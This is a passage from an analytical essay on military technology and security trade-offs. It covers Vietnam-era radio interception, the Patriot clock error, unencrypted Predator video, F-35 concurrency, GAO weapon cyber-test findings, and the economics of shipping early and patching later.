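In December 1969, soldiers of the 1st Infantry Division found a North Vietnamese intercept unit while searching Binh Duong province, near Saigon. Maneld dates the find to Christmas Day, while Vietnam War Commemoration's *Discovery of North Vietnamese Intelligence Operation* gives 20 December. The soldiers captured 12 of the unit's 18 members, its radio equipment and about 2,000 documents. The unit's logs contained transcripts of thousands of American voice messages, and the prisoners confirmed that they warned their commanders by telephone wire or courier.

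In one conversation from captured intercept material, one American asked another at 8:55 a.m. whether he had heard the warning about "heavy artillery", which meant B-52 bombers. He then gave the map coordinates and said the warning ran until 11:30, which gave anyone listening up to two hours and 35 minutes to get away.

The enemy also learned enough to impersonate American operators. The Army counted 73 attempts between January 1964 and July 1967, of which at least 23 were partly successful, and the deceptions led to the loss of at least eight helicopters. Encryption would have kept impostors off the radio unless they had captured a working set and its key.

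It is much harder to say how many people died because of what the enemy overheard. A staff officer of the 1st Infantry Division mentioned, within hearing of an open line, that an operation would take place 35 kilometers to the north the next day. A monitor reported the remark, but the division did not change its plan. The landing force met unexpectedly heavy resistance and lost about 58 men killed and 82 wounded. The commander of the monitoring battalion blamed the open line, which is plausible but unproven.

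### Purple Dragon

By 1966 it was clear that the North Vietnamese often knew about air raids in advance. Between January and September that year, 228 fixed-wing aircraft were lost on missions against North Vietnam, according to a history quoted by Station HYPO, a blog on naval codebreaking. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved an inquiry, named Purple Dragon, to find the leaks. Starting in December, its teams followed each kind of operation from planning to completion and interviewed everyone involved.

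The investigating teams found that the enemy was getting warning of 80 to 90 percent of the raids on North Vietnam in the Rolling Thunder campaign. The warning averaged 30 minutes for Navy missions and 45 minutes for Air Force missions. According to Boak, insecure communications were the main source of advance knowledge in two-thirds of the cases the teams investigated.

Some of the worst leaks were official announcements. To keep other aircraft out of the way of B-52s, air traffic centers published unclassified notices that included the bombers' expected arrival time at a rendezvous point over the sea. From that time, analysts on the Purple Dragon inquiry predicted the place and hour of strikes with more than 80 percent accuracy. An NSA analyst described the altitude notices as a communications security problem, but Colonel Jim Chance, who ran the inquiry, considered them an operations problem.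 The Air Force solved much of it by reserving a permanent corridor and blocks of altitude, so it no longer had to announce each flight.

Encryption mattered more for the reconnaissance drones that the Air Force sent over North Vietnam. Bien Hoa air base sent flight plans to Da Nang, where helicopters recovered the drones, and protected the plans only with a paper code. Purple Dragon staff predicted 18 of 24 missions from the length and outward features of the messages. In Boak's account, the Air Force soon replaced the code with machine encryption, and drone losses fell the next day. When losses rose again, the staff suspected the launch aircraft's distinctive call signs, and changing these helped for a few weeks. The Air Force then put NESTOR aboard the launch aircraft. Losses eventually fell from as many as two or three drones a week to one or two a year.

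Wolfe and colleagues give a different timeline, in which the recovery rate had doubled from 35 to 70 percent by November 1967, after the Air Force introduced better paper codes but before it began using machine encryption in January 1968. If they are right, the paper codes, a quick and modest improvement, produced much of the gain. Both they and Boak warn that other changes may have affected the losses, and Boak mentions more maneuverable drones and better jamming of enemy radar.

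### Should the troops have stayed off the radio?

The captured transcripts are strong evidence against relying on insecure radios, but commanders had reasons for accepting the risk. The 1st Cavalry Division once changed all its call signs, and the confusion hampered operations so badly that it changed them back. Its signal officer, Colonel Tom Nicholson, defended the permanent call sign "DUSTOFF" for medical helicopters. The enemy may have been listening, but any soldier could call for help without looking up a call sign, and Nicholson believed this saved many lives.

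The division's commander, General Harry Kinnard, thought his troops moved too fast for the enemy to use what it overheard. He was probably right about a pilot's warning or a call for a medical helicopter. Nicholson said that officers generally spoke in the clear only about the next few hours or that day, and used secure means for plans more than 24 hours ahead. But the captured B-52 warning was useful to the enemy at less than three hours' notice, so speaking in the clear about even the next few hours could be dangerous.

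### Would a weaker encryptor have protected more?

A simpler device can protect more conversations than a stronger one if many more people use it. Roughly, the share protected is

u × s

where u is the share of sensitive talk that users encrypt and s is the chance that the encryption holds. Suppose that troops encrypt a tenth of this talk with an unbreakable device. The protected share is 0.1 × 1, or 10 percent. If they encrypted half of it with a device that held only 40 percent of the time, the share would be 20 percent.

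The best evidence for this view is the record of the approved paper codes, which were weaker than NESTOR but available sooner. Wolfe and colleagues found no evidence that the enemy had read any approved American system by January 1968, apart from occasional messages in manual codes that operators had misused, though the enemy would have hidden any success. Boak also reports a dispute within the NSA over whether its standards were so high that they drove users away and left their communications with no protection at all. He thought each side had a case and generally favored compromise.

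The evidence against it is that people say more when they believe a link is secure. The drone planners sent times and places in a weak code, sometimes a week or more ahead, and troops were more willing to broadcast their positions when they had home-made codes. In the formula, a link that people trusted would increase both the amount of sensitive talk and the share encrypted.

A weaker cipher might have made the KY-38 lighter, although it is unclear whether the electronics of 1964 allowed a much lighter set. It would not have supplied the missing cables or made AM radios work with FM ones. The NSA could have helped sooner by testing NESTOR with badly tuned radios, shipping the cables with it and letting more stations share a key. Of these, only sharing keys more widely would have reduced security. Waiting for the next generation would not have helped, because NESTOR's successor, VINSON, arrived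 in 1975, two years after American combat forces left Vietnam.

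## Weapons run by software: Patriot, Predator and the F-35, 1991 to 2018

To fix NESTOR's problems in Vietnam, the Americans had to ship cables, tune radios by hand or build a new encryptor. Software is easier to change. If a program controls where a radar searches or when a missile turns, engineers can change the weapon's behavior after delivery by sending every unit a new version, as drone makers in Ukraine have done since 2022. This should shrink the retrofit bill, R, in the formula from the first section, and so strengthen the case for fielding early.

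But every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so an enemy who finds a flaw in one captured weapon can use it against all the others. A repair also has to run on the weapon's existing computer, which may be decades old, and somebody has to test it and get it to the front. In the American cases below, writing the repair often took less time than testing and delivering it.

### The Patriot's clock

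On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot air defense battery guarding Dhahran's air base did not fire because its radar was searching for the Scud in the wrong place. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), then called the General Accounting Office, audits the US government for Congress. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to a rounding error.

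When a Patriot radar detected a possible Scud, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where a real Scud would appear next. It then processed echoes only from that area, called the range gate, and tracked the object as a Scud if it turned up there.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer had to convert that count into seconds. One-tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one-third has none in decimals, and the computer could hold only 24 binary digits at a time. GAO's figures match a value of one-tenth cut off after 23 binary places. The smallest step the computer could then represent was 1/8,388,608, and a tenth of 8,388,608 is 838,860.8. The computer kept the whole number and dropped the 0.8, so each tick of the clock came out short by

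0.8 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

A hundred hours contain 3,600,000 ticks, which makes the total error

3,600,000 × 0.8 / 8,388,608 ≈ 0.343 seconds

A Scud travels several hundred meters in that time.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Displacement of the range gate (meters) | Displacement as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
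| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Once the displacement reached 50 percent, the Scud was outside the gate and the Patriot could not track it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO's displacement figure of 687 meters implies that the Scud was moving somewhat faster than the 3,750 miles per hour GAO gives elsewhere. At the lower speed, the displacement would have been about 575 meters, and the Patriot would still have failed.

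The flaw had been harmless in the job the Patriot was built for. Its designers expected it to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, at speeds up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move after a few hours so that the enemy could not find it. Against such a target, the gate would have been off by about nine meters after four hours of running. In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in place for days and faced a much faster missile that no Patriot had engaged before.

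### A warning two weeks earlier

Patriots had no built-in data recorder. American commanders declined to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders would shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders attached them, and on 11 February the Army's Patriot office in Alabama received Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift after eight hours.

Army officials thought the Israelis were unusual in running their batteries for so long, but they still released a correction on 16 February. They did not work out from the same data that a displacement of 20 percent after eight hours would grow to 50 percent after twenty. On 21 February they warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could displace the gate, but did not say how long that meant. Rebooting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock and removed the error.

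The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Engineers had taken five days to write and release it, and the Army took another ten to arrange wartime flights and trucks.

The Patriot failure at Dhahran was a reliability fault in a system that the Army had hurriedly adapted to a new target. Iraq did not cause the fault and did not need to know about it for its Scud to get through. The failure is weak evidence against fielding the Patriot early, because Dhahran would otherwise have had no missile defense in 1991. The number of Scuds that Patriots stopped elsewhere is disputed, but the Patriot left the soldiers in the barracks worse off only if they trusted it and took fewer precautions.

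The case shows that quick repair depends on much more than quick programming. The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and each change put a battery out of action for at least an hour or two. It could justify those interruptions because it was learning about the Scud from every launch. But it lacked a way to record faults and someone to tell the crews to restart their computers before the twentieth hour.

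Weak testing was common in military software at the time. In a wider review of software in critical defense systems, GAO found that programs had tested against inaccurate models or never tested the complete system together.

### Why Predator sent its video unencrypted

The Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft that the United States began using in the 1990s, sent live video to crews and troops on the ground, and anyone with a suitable receiver could watch it. In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that Iranian-backed Shiite militants in Iraq had regularly captured the video with programs such as SkyGrabber, which cost $25.95 online, according to the excerpt in Small Wars Journal's *Insurgents hack U.S. drones* (2009). Russian programmers had written SkyGrabber to pirate satellite television.

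The flaw was in the video link. The Aviationist's *Even Predator UAVs face Information Security problems* (2009) explains that receiving the video did not let the militants take over the aircraft or interfere with its flight. Evidence of the interception came from recordings saved on the militants' laptops.

In *Intercepting U.S. Surveillance Videos* (2009), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote that encrypting video was hard when engineers designed the Predator. He suspected that the video was also left unencrypted because of cost and the difficulty of managing keys. Everyone who needs to see encrypted video must hold the right key, and the NSA had already struggled to distribute NESTOR keys widely enough.

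*Insurgents Hack U.S. Drones* (Willison, 2009) quotes a Journal passage in which former and serving officials gave similar reasons. They said a repair would have delayed the aircraft and raised its price, and some worried that encryption would slow the sharing of urgent video within the US military and with allies. That last concern was operational, because video does not help a patrol that cannot open it in time.

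### Ten years to close the gap

CBS, which Bellovin cites, reported that the Pentagon had known about the weakness for at least ten years. *US fixed drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents* (2009) quotes an anonymous defense official who told reporters on the day of the Journal's story that this was "an old issue that's been addressed". Another press report, *US drones hacked by Iraqi insurgents*, reposted by the blogger marcosalas (2009), said that the military had identified and fixed the flaw within the previous 12 months.

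These dates conflict unless the military had known of the weakness in general and only recently identified how the militants were using it. The assurance that the problem was over is also doubtful. Mark (2009), in *Militants Hack Unencrypted Drone Feeds*, still described the video as unencrypted on the same day, and an official answering an embarrassing story has an incentive to say the problem is over. The repair took about a decade at best. Bellovin also relayed a Wired report that the same weakness affected most US warplanes, so securing the Predator alone would not have been enough.

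Unencrypted live video fails even the lenient test the Army applied to M-209 messages. The enemy can see it at the same time as its intended viewers, so a militant who recognized his own street could leave.

Military officials said they had no proof that the militants had altered a drone's flight or disrupted a mission. This is only mildly reassuring, because if a man saw that a drone was watching him and walked away, its crew would have recorded an uneventful flight, not a disrupted mission. The laptops are evidence that the militants watched the video, but they don't establish how often watching it helped them escape.

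Popular Science's *Insurgents Hack Predator Video Feed With $26 Software* (2009) says that drones had transformed how the United States wages war, and by then the military relied on them heavily in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Most of the people the drones watched presumably never saw the video. The United States probably would not have done better by keeping the Predator out of service through the 1990s while engineers worked on encrypting its signal.

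That does not excuse leaving the flaw in place for the next ten years, because once the aircraft was flying, the military could have kept using it while adding encryption to new aircraft and receivers. Each aircraft and receiver delivered without encryption made the retrofit larger. The officials who worried about delay seem to have kept treating fast deployment and security as alternatives long after the aircraft was in service.

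### Building the F-35 before testing it

Concurrency means starting to produce a weapon before engineers have finished developing and testing it. If everything goes well, it saves years. If testing then reveals a fault, the manufacturer has to change the design and somebody has to modify every aircraft already built. The resulting bill is roughly

R = k × m × r

where k is the number of aircraft built each month, m is the number of months until testers find the fault and r is the cost of repairing one aircraft. A factory that builds ten aircraft a month for two years before testers find a fault costing $1 million per aircraft to repair has run up a bill of $240 million for that fault alone.

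The best-known example is the F-35, a fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps and for allied countries. In February 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of weapons buying, called the decision to put it into production years before its first test flight "acquisition malpractice". He said officials had trusted their design tools and computer simulations to prevent unpleasant surprises in testing, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Kendall admitted that the Pentagon "didn't model everything as precisely as we thought", according to Breaking Defense (2012).

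Production stayed well ahead of testing after his speech. The Pentagon's operational testing office found that by November 2012 the F-35 program had completed about 34 percent of its planned flight testing and was starting the fifth of 11 initial production lots. Durability tests of the airframe were still going on for all three versions of the aircraft.

Kendall's criticism concerned faults that appear without enemy action. Concurrency also raises the cost of repairing security flaws in the same way, and the air force has to fly several versions with different weaknesses for some time.

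### The same bargain with a new computer

Software allows a newer kind of concurrency, in which the manufacturer delivers the finished aircraft first and its programs later. The F-35 needed new computer hardware and software, called Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), to run a large package of improvements called Block 4. When the software was not ready, the Pentagon stopped accepting new jets for a year. It resumed in July 2024 with what Defense One (2025) calls a "truncated" version of TR-3.

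According to Losey (2024), in *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*, the Pentagon had accepted 36 of these jets by mid-September and was withholding $5 million from its payment for each one until it could fly in combat. If that applied to all 36, the total withheld was $180 million. At first pilots could use the jets only for basic training flights. In June 2026, almost two years after deliveries resumed, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* said that the TR-3 jets still could not fly in combat.

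GAO blamed the TR-3 delays on unstable software and on problems with the quality and late delivery of the main processor, so a software update alone could not fix them. The average F-35 delivered in 2024 was 238 days late, up from 61 days the year before, according to KERA News (2025). GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reported that Block 4 was more than $6 billion over its original estimate and at least five years late, with a reduced list of improvements. Those overruns resulted from problems with the upgrade as well as from concurrency, so they should not all be attributed to the decision that Kendall criticized.

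GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) gives the latest figures on the share of F-35s that work. The table below combines these figures with the size of the American fleet to estimate how many aircraft were usable on an average day.

| | Fiscal year 2021 | Fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US F-35 fleet | about 450 | over 800 |
| Share able to fly at least one of their missions | 67% | 44% |
| Rough number of aircraft | 300 | 350 |
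| Share able to fly all their missions | 38% | 25% |
| Rough number of aircraft | 170 | 200 |

The services therefore added about 350 aircraft but gained perhaps 50 that could fly a mission on a given day. These numbers are approximate because the rates cover only aircraft that units possess, and the fleet grew during each year. Air Force officials attributed the decline in 2025 partly to new jets that arrived unfit for any mission because their software was late. They also blamed corrosion and a shortage of parts.

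The F-35 program office traced many of these problems to an early preference for buying aircraft over building the capacity to repair them. It also found that continuous development had left several configurations in service, each needing its own parts and maintenance. The office now wants about $13.7 billion more than planned through fiscal year 2031, mostly for spare parts and repairs. It hopes this will raise the share of aircraft able to perform at least one of their missions to 80 percent by 2030, and the share able to perform all of them to 65 percent.

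The F-35 program's chief acknowledged to Congress that the fleet had outgrown its support system (Scanlon, 2026, *F-35 program chief warns fleet has outgrown its support system*). Four months later, the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin agreed on a ten-year framework for at least 850 more jets. Congress still has to approve and fund the deal (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*).

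### Would waiting have been better?

Supporters of the early start can point to the aircraft the F-35 replaces, including the F-16 and the Marine Corps' AV-8B Harriers and older F/A-18 Hornets. Every year of delay would have kept these aircraft, which lack the F-35's stealth and sensors, in front-line service. Kendall himself later called the F-35 "an incredibly good weapon system" and said it had taken so long because it was so complex, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

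Time argued in 2012 that no threat had justified the rush and that the Pentagon should have improved its older fighters until the F-35 was ready. The United States had a comfortable lead in air power when production began, so each month of earlier delivery was worth less than it would have been to Britain in 1939. That lead made b small in the formula, while retrofits were expensive.

Fourteen years later, the argument for the early start looks somewhat better. F-35s flew heavily in combat during Operation Epic Fury, according to SOFX. A program that had waited for complete testing would probably have had fewer jets and fewer experienced pilots and mechanics, though a larger share of its jets might have been in working order. Nobody can say how many F-35s a slower program would have had ready for that war. The Pentagon also had a middle option, which was to build a handful a year for testing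 and training and increase production as the results came in.

### What happened when testers attacked American weapons

The Patriot and the F-35 had faults that appeared without an enemy attack. The public has a much harder time learning whether an enemy could break into such weapons, because the Pentagon classifies its test results. In October 2018, GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* publicly summarized the results without naming the weapons.

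GAO's auditors read reports on tests from 2012 to 2017, in which military teams tried to hack weapons in the later stages of development. The teams found flaws that could make a mission fail in nearly every major program they tested. One team of two people got into a system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another took over the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system while the operators tried to respond. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue.

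The testers mostly used simple methods. Several programs had installed commercial software without changing the factory password, so testers looked it up on the internet. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. In another system, designers had carefully restricted what each type of user could do, but the parts of the system exchanged messages without encryption. An ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in those messages and log in as the administrator.

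A Pentagon test official told GAO that the reported times, in hours and seconds, were a poor measure of security because a determined enemy could spend months or years attacking a system. The objection is fair, but it doesn't make the weapons look safer, since the testers had less time than such an enemy would. Tests usually lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours.

Many operators did not notice the attacks. One team worked inside a system for several weeks without being detected, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity easy to spot. On one weapon, the intrusion detection software identified the team, but its warning light was always red and the operators had learned to ignore it.

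In another test, the team imitated an attack by restarting the system so that it could not do its job. The operators did not suspect anything because the system often crashed for no apparent reason. When a weapon reaches its operators with many reliability faults, they learn to treat an attack as another fault.

### Flaws that programs already knew about

Programs did not always fix the flaws that testers found. One program had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws identified in an earlier assessment, and testers used the old flaws to take control again. Officials said they had worked out a solution but that it had not been put in place because of a contractor's mistake. On a different weapon, testers exploited ten flaws from previous assessments.

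Some delays in installing software patches had better reasons. A faulty patch that upsets an aircraft's controls in flight could kill the crew. Officials in one program were supposed to install patches within 21 days of their release, but fully testing one could take months. Some weapons could receive new software only when they returned to particular bases. A weapon may therefore operate for a long time with a flaw that both its owners and its enemies know about, because software companies usually announce what their patches fix.

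Officials in several programs thought the tests were unrealistic because the teams received design details and access that an enemy would lack. Testers and NSA officials replied that real attackers have far more time and money, and that the extra information stands in for what such attackers could discover. The testers have the better argument. They also worked under restrictions that no enemy would accept, such as a ban on attacking a contractor's network that one weapon was connected to.

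GAO's findings have limits. Programs can repair flaws before a weapon enters service, and GAO did not claim that its examples were typical of every system. Testers' success in breaking into an American weapon also does not prove that any foreign government has done so. A government that had would have good reason to keep it secret, as the Allies did when they broke Enigma.

The lack of security requirements explains more of what GAO found than haste does. GAO and others had warned the Pentagon about the danger of hacking since the early 1990s, and many of the weapons spent years in development. But until about 2014, the Pentagon's main rules for designing weapons did not require protection against hackers. Program offices tried to avoid security tests because they had no security standard to meet. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably had a generation of weapons whose designers had not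 adequately considered security.

### Slow and still untested

In March 2021 GAO reported that weapons programs were getting more security testing and better access to experts. But some contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, and contractors have to deliver only what the contract says. The previous year GAO had called the Pentagon's efforts across its weapons programs "inconsistent", according to Doubleday (2020), in *GAO*.

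GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published that July, is less encouraging. GAO found that fewer of the largest programs than a year earlier had completed security assessments before the milestones those assessments should inform. Among programs on a faster route, which should produce a prototype or a usable weapon within five years, only 4 of 19 had completed the recommended assessments, or planned to, before moving to the next stage, compared with 3 of 12 the year before.

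The faster programs may have less time for such tests, as critics of speed would expect. But ordinary programs are slow for reasons other than security. Large programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver even a first usable version, and GAO mostly blames technology that was not ready. Of 40 programs that entered the faster route between 2018 and 2025, 18 also began with immature technology. GAO recommended that the Pentagon develop such technology separately and start a rapid program only when it is ready, and the Pentagon agreed.

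Adding security late can also cause delay and expense. The E-7A, a radar aircraft that the Air Force is adapting from an existing design, needed security engineering that its original estimate had left out, which helped raise its software cost.

The new radar for the B-52 bomber, which the Air Force expects to fly through the 2050s, combines most of these problems. The Air Force planned to start production of the radar in fiscal year 2026, nearly 31 months late, with very little flight testing complete. Officials consider this a reasonable risk because fighters already use the radar and the old one badly needs replacing. But they plan to hold two important security tests after production starts, when GAO says there may be too little time or money to fix what the tests find.

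## What economics says about moving first and securing later, 1988 to 2026

In the American cases, companies earned money by delivering weapons, while soldiers and taxpayers bore most of the harm when a weapon had a flaw. Economists and business scholars have studied similar arrangements in commercial markets, asking how much a firm gains by entering first and when it is profitable to sell a faulty product and repair it later. Hardly any of this work is about weapons, and several of its assumptions do not hold in war.

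### What a pioneer gains, in a market and in a war

In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools taught that the first firm in a market could expect to stay ahead. *First-mover advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed the research and identified three advantages, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. A pioneer may hold a lead in technology because it has been learning for longer. It may seize scarce assets, such as the best sites or distributors. Its customers may stay because switching to another product would be costly or inconvenient.

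These advantages work differently when one state buys the product and the main imitator is its enemy. Firms protect what they learn with patents and secrecy, but an enemy ignores patents, and secrecy about a device tends to end once the enemy recovers one from a crashed bomber. Experience in using a system is harder to capture. A captured Chain Home receiver would not have given Germany the four years of practice behind the Dowding system.

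Seizing scarce assets first usually matters less in war, because a country can't buy up its enemy's engineers and factories. The exception is a material or component that both sides have to import.

A company that wins the first contract for a radio or a fighter can expect years of orders for parts and upgrades, because the armed forces train and equip themselves around its product and switching becomes expensive. The same switching costs hurt the state when it has to replace insecure equipment, as Germany would have had to do with tens of thousands of Enigma machines.

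Lieberman and Montgomery also described the drawbacks of going first, which *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) summarizes. Imitators can acquire the technology for less than the pioneer spent developing it. Technology and customers' needs may shift after the pioneer has committed itself, and a comfortable leader may be slow to invest again.

An enemy can often spend even less by countering a device without learning to build one. German engineers had a receiver for H2S signals in service more than a year before their own magnetron radar was ready for trials. Early choices are risky for weapons too. The Patriot's designers expected it to face aircraft and cruise missiles, but its crews had to use it against Scuds.

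### Counting the pioneers that failed

Before 1993 the evidence seemed to favor pioneers strongly. Most of it came from PIMS, a database of self-reported business information, in which pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent. Golder and Tellis distrusted this figure because PIMS left out firms that had failed and relied on one person at each business to say whether it had been "one of the pioneers". People at successful firms tend to remember their firms as pioneers, and 52 percent of the businesses in PIMS said they were, including competitors in the same market.

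Golder and Tellis identified the first firm to sell each of 36 kinds of product, from sewing machines to video recorders, using 450 articles and 125 books written when the products were new. They counted a firm as a failure if it had stopped selling the product under its original brand.

| | Pioneers in PIMS | Pioneers in the historical record | Early leaders in the historical record |
|---|---|---|---|
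| Failed | not counted | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 29% | 10% | 28% |
| Still lead their market | almost half | 11% | 53% |

Leaving out failed firms explains about half of the difference in market share. The 19 surviving pioneers averaged 19 percent, and counting the 17 failures as zero lowers the average to 10 percent. Misidentifying the pioneer probably explains much of the rest. One earlier study treated Miller Lite as the first light beer, although Trommer's Red Letter had gone on sale 14 years earlier.

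The early leaders in the table are the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow. They entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, or five years after it for products introduced since the Second World War. The comparison is biased in their favor because, unlike pioneers, they were selected for already leading the market. The results also depend on how products are defined. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a follower because 3M was already selling office copiers, but Xerox would count as a pioneer if copying onto plain paper were a separate product.

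Later researchers have mostly looked for the conditions that favor pioneers. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in a 2003 study, described in UCLA Anderson Review, that going first reduced long-term profits on average. In 2005 Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla concluded that pioneers did best where the market and the technology changed slowly. European companies that pioneered second-generation mobile phone service lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

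*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* reached a similar result for 36 product categories. Pioneers failed more often where "vintage effects" were strong, meaning that later entrants benefited from newer technology. Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well".

War is a hard environment for pioneers by that standard, because the enemy is trying to make their technology obsolete. But armed forces may need an advantage for only a short time. The postwar pioneers that Golder and Tellis studied led their markets for a median of five years, which might disappoint an investor but would have been ample for Britain in 1940.

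Golder and Tellis attribute early leaders' success to their willingness to commit large resources. The radar race of the 1930s fits this explanation well, since Germany had the better radar set but Britain had committed far more to its chain of radar stations.

### Why software firms ship early

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity results from bad incentives at least as much as from bad engineering. A software product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy costs far more than the rest, and customers find it expensive to switch. Markets like this often end up with one dominant firm, so speed is extremely valuable. Anderson considered it perfectly rational for a firm to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3".

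Security can make a new product less attractive. An operating system needs other companies to write programs for it, and strict controls make their work harder. A firm trying to attract those companies has a reason to leave the controls out until it dominates the market.

Anderson also expected trouble wherever the party that could protect a system was not the one that would suffer if it failed. When a customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks became careless and suffered much more fraud than American banks, which spent less on security but used the money more effectively.

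Buyers often cannot tell a secure product from an insecure one. Anderson compares this with a market of 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, which look the same to a buyer. Buyers will offer about $2,000, the owners of good cars will refuse to sell, and only bad cars will remain on sale, at a price of $1,000. Independent evaluation should prevent this, but a seller who chooses and pays the evaluator will look for the one who asks the fewest questions.

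Unlike the car buyer, a defense ministry can test a weapon by attacking it before paying for it. The American testers whose results GAO published in 2018 worked for the buyer, as Anderson would have wanted. But some program offices tried to avoid those tests, so the Pentagon knew little more about its purchases than the car buyer does.

Another of Anderson's arguments supports speed, perhaps more than he intended. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and each takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year can expect to find one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year can expect to find 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, so there is a 99 percent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug. (Anderson has the defender finding 100,000 bugs, or 10 percent, which would take 100 million hours.) If this is right, another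 year of testing before fielding hardly reduces p, the chance that the enemy exploits the system.

The argument assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find. The flaws in GAO's report, such as unchanged factory passwords, were easy to find, and removing them would have made an attacker's work much harder. Anderson suggests keeping the part of a system that enforces security small enough to check thoroughly, and looking for single fixes that remove many bugs at once. Both remedies depend more on good design than on long testing.

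### Sell first, fix later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) presents a mathematical model of the software industry's habit of releasing products early and patching them later. A firm chooses when to release a product and how much to invest in patching it. An earlier release reaches customers sooner but contains more bugs.

The best choice depends on the size of the market, because a patch costs about the same to write however many people install it. A $1 million patch costs $100 per customer if there are 10,000 customers and 10 cents per customer if there are 10 million. A manufacturer of physical goods has to repair every unit, so its repair bill grows with its sales.

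A software firm with a larger market therefore has reason to release earlier, with more bugs, and patch later. The more it invests in patching, the earlier it can release. In a market with two firms, the one that offers customers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get it sooner and receive better support.

Both the 2003 paper and the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* conclude that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is presumably because its high price keeps some customers away, leaving fewer to share the cost of patching. Early release can therefore benefit users as well as sellers.

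Users benefit from an early release if they gain a lot from having the product sooner, the bugs do limited harm before a patch arrives, and the firm fixes them as promised. *The effect of liability and patch release on software security* finds that patching can help if patches are cheap for the vendor to develop or for customers to install. Arora, Telang and Hao (2008) conclude, however, that vendors typically release security patches more slowly than is best for society. They suggest that a public body can influence vendors by setting how long they have before it publishes a flaw.

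Several of these conditions fail in war. Detecting flaws is a bigger problem than the small number of customers, because an enemy who finds a flaw won't report it as a customer would. The small number of customers is not a serious problem, since a $10 million patch for 800 fighters costs $12,500 per aircraft, a tiny fraction of a fighter's price.

Installing a patch can also take a weapon out of service, as it did for the Patriot batteries that had to shut down for each update. A patch cannot help a bomber crew that a fighter has already shot down, whereas someone whose word processor crashes can buy the next version. An enemy can save a flaw and exploit it in every copy of a weapon on the first day of an offensive, when losing the weapon would do the most harm.

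### A supplier who bears a tenth of the harm

The formula from the first section can include Anderson's point about who suffers. By fielding now, the state gains b × min(m, T) and expects to lose p × c × X + R. In the invented example where exploitation lasts 24 months, the gain is 80 and the expected loss is 200 (180 from exploitation and 20 from retrofits), so the state should wait for the secure version.

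Suppose that the supplier gains as much as the state from early delivery and pays for the retrofit, but bears only a tenth of the harm. Its expected cost is

0.1 × 180 + 20 = 38

so the supplier comes out 42 ahead by delivering now, while the state ends up 120 behind. The state would rather wait if exploitation would last longer than 8 months. The supplier would rather wait only if it would last longer than 80.

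Most projects can choose a date in between. Suppose the chance of exploitation starts at 50 percent and halves with every three months of security work. This example also assumes the lead would last at least a year, and it ignores retrofits.

| Months of security work before fielding | Benefit lost by waiting | Expected harm from exploitation | Total cost to the state | Total cost to a supplier who bears a tenth of the harm |
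|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 180 | 180 | 18 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 120 | 39 |
| 6 | 60 | 45 | 105 | 65 |
| 9 | 90 | 23 | 113 | 92 |
| 12 | 120 | 11 | 131 | 121 |

Of these dates, the state does best to field the system after six months, while the supplier does best to deliver it immediately, even though neither has misjudged the enemy or the technology.

The supplier and the state prefer different delivery dates when the supplier's share of the gain is much larger than its share of the harm. If the state also pays the supplier to carry out the retrofit, the supplier has even more reason to deliver early. If the supplier instead had a tenth each of the gain, the harm and the retrofit bill in the original example, it would lose 12 by delivering now and would want to wait, as the state does.

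Under some contracts, however, a company recovers its costs plus a fee during development, so it can profit from delay whether or not it spends the time on security. This is one reason to be careful about blaming all insecure weapons on rushed contractors.

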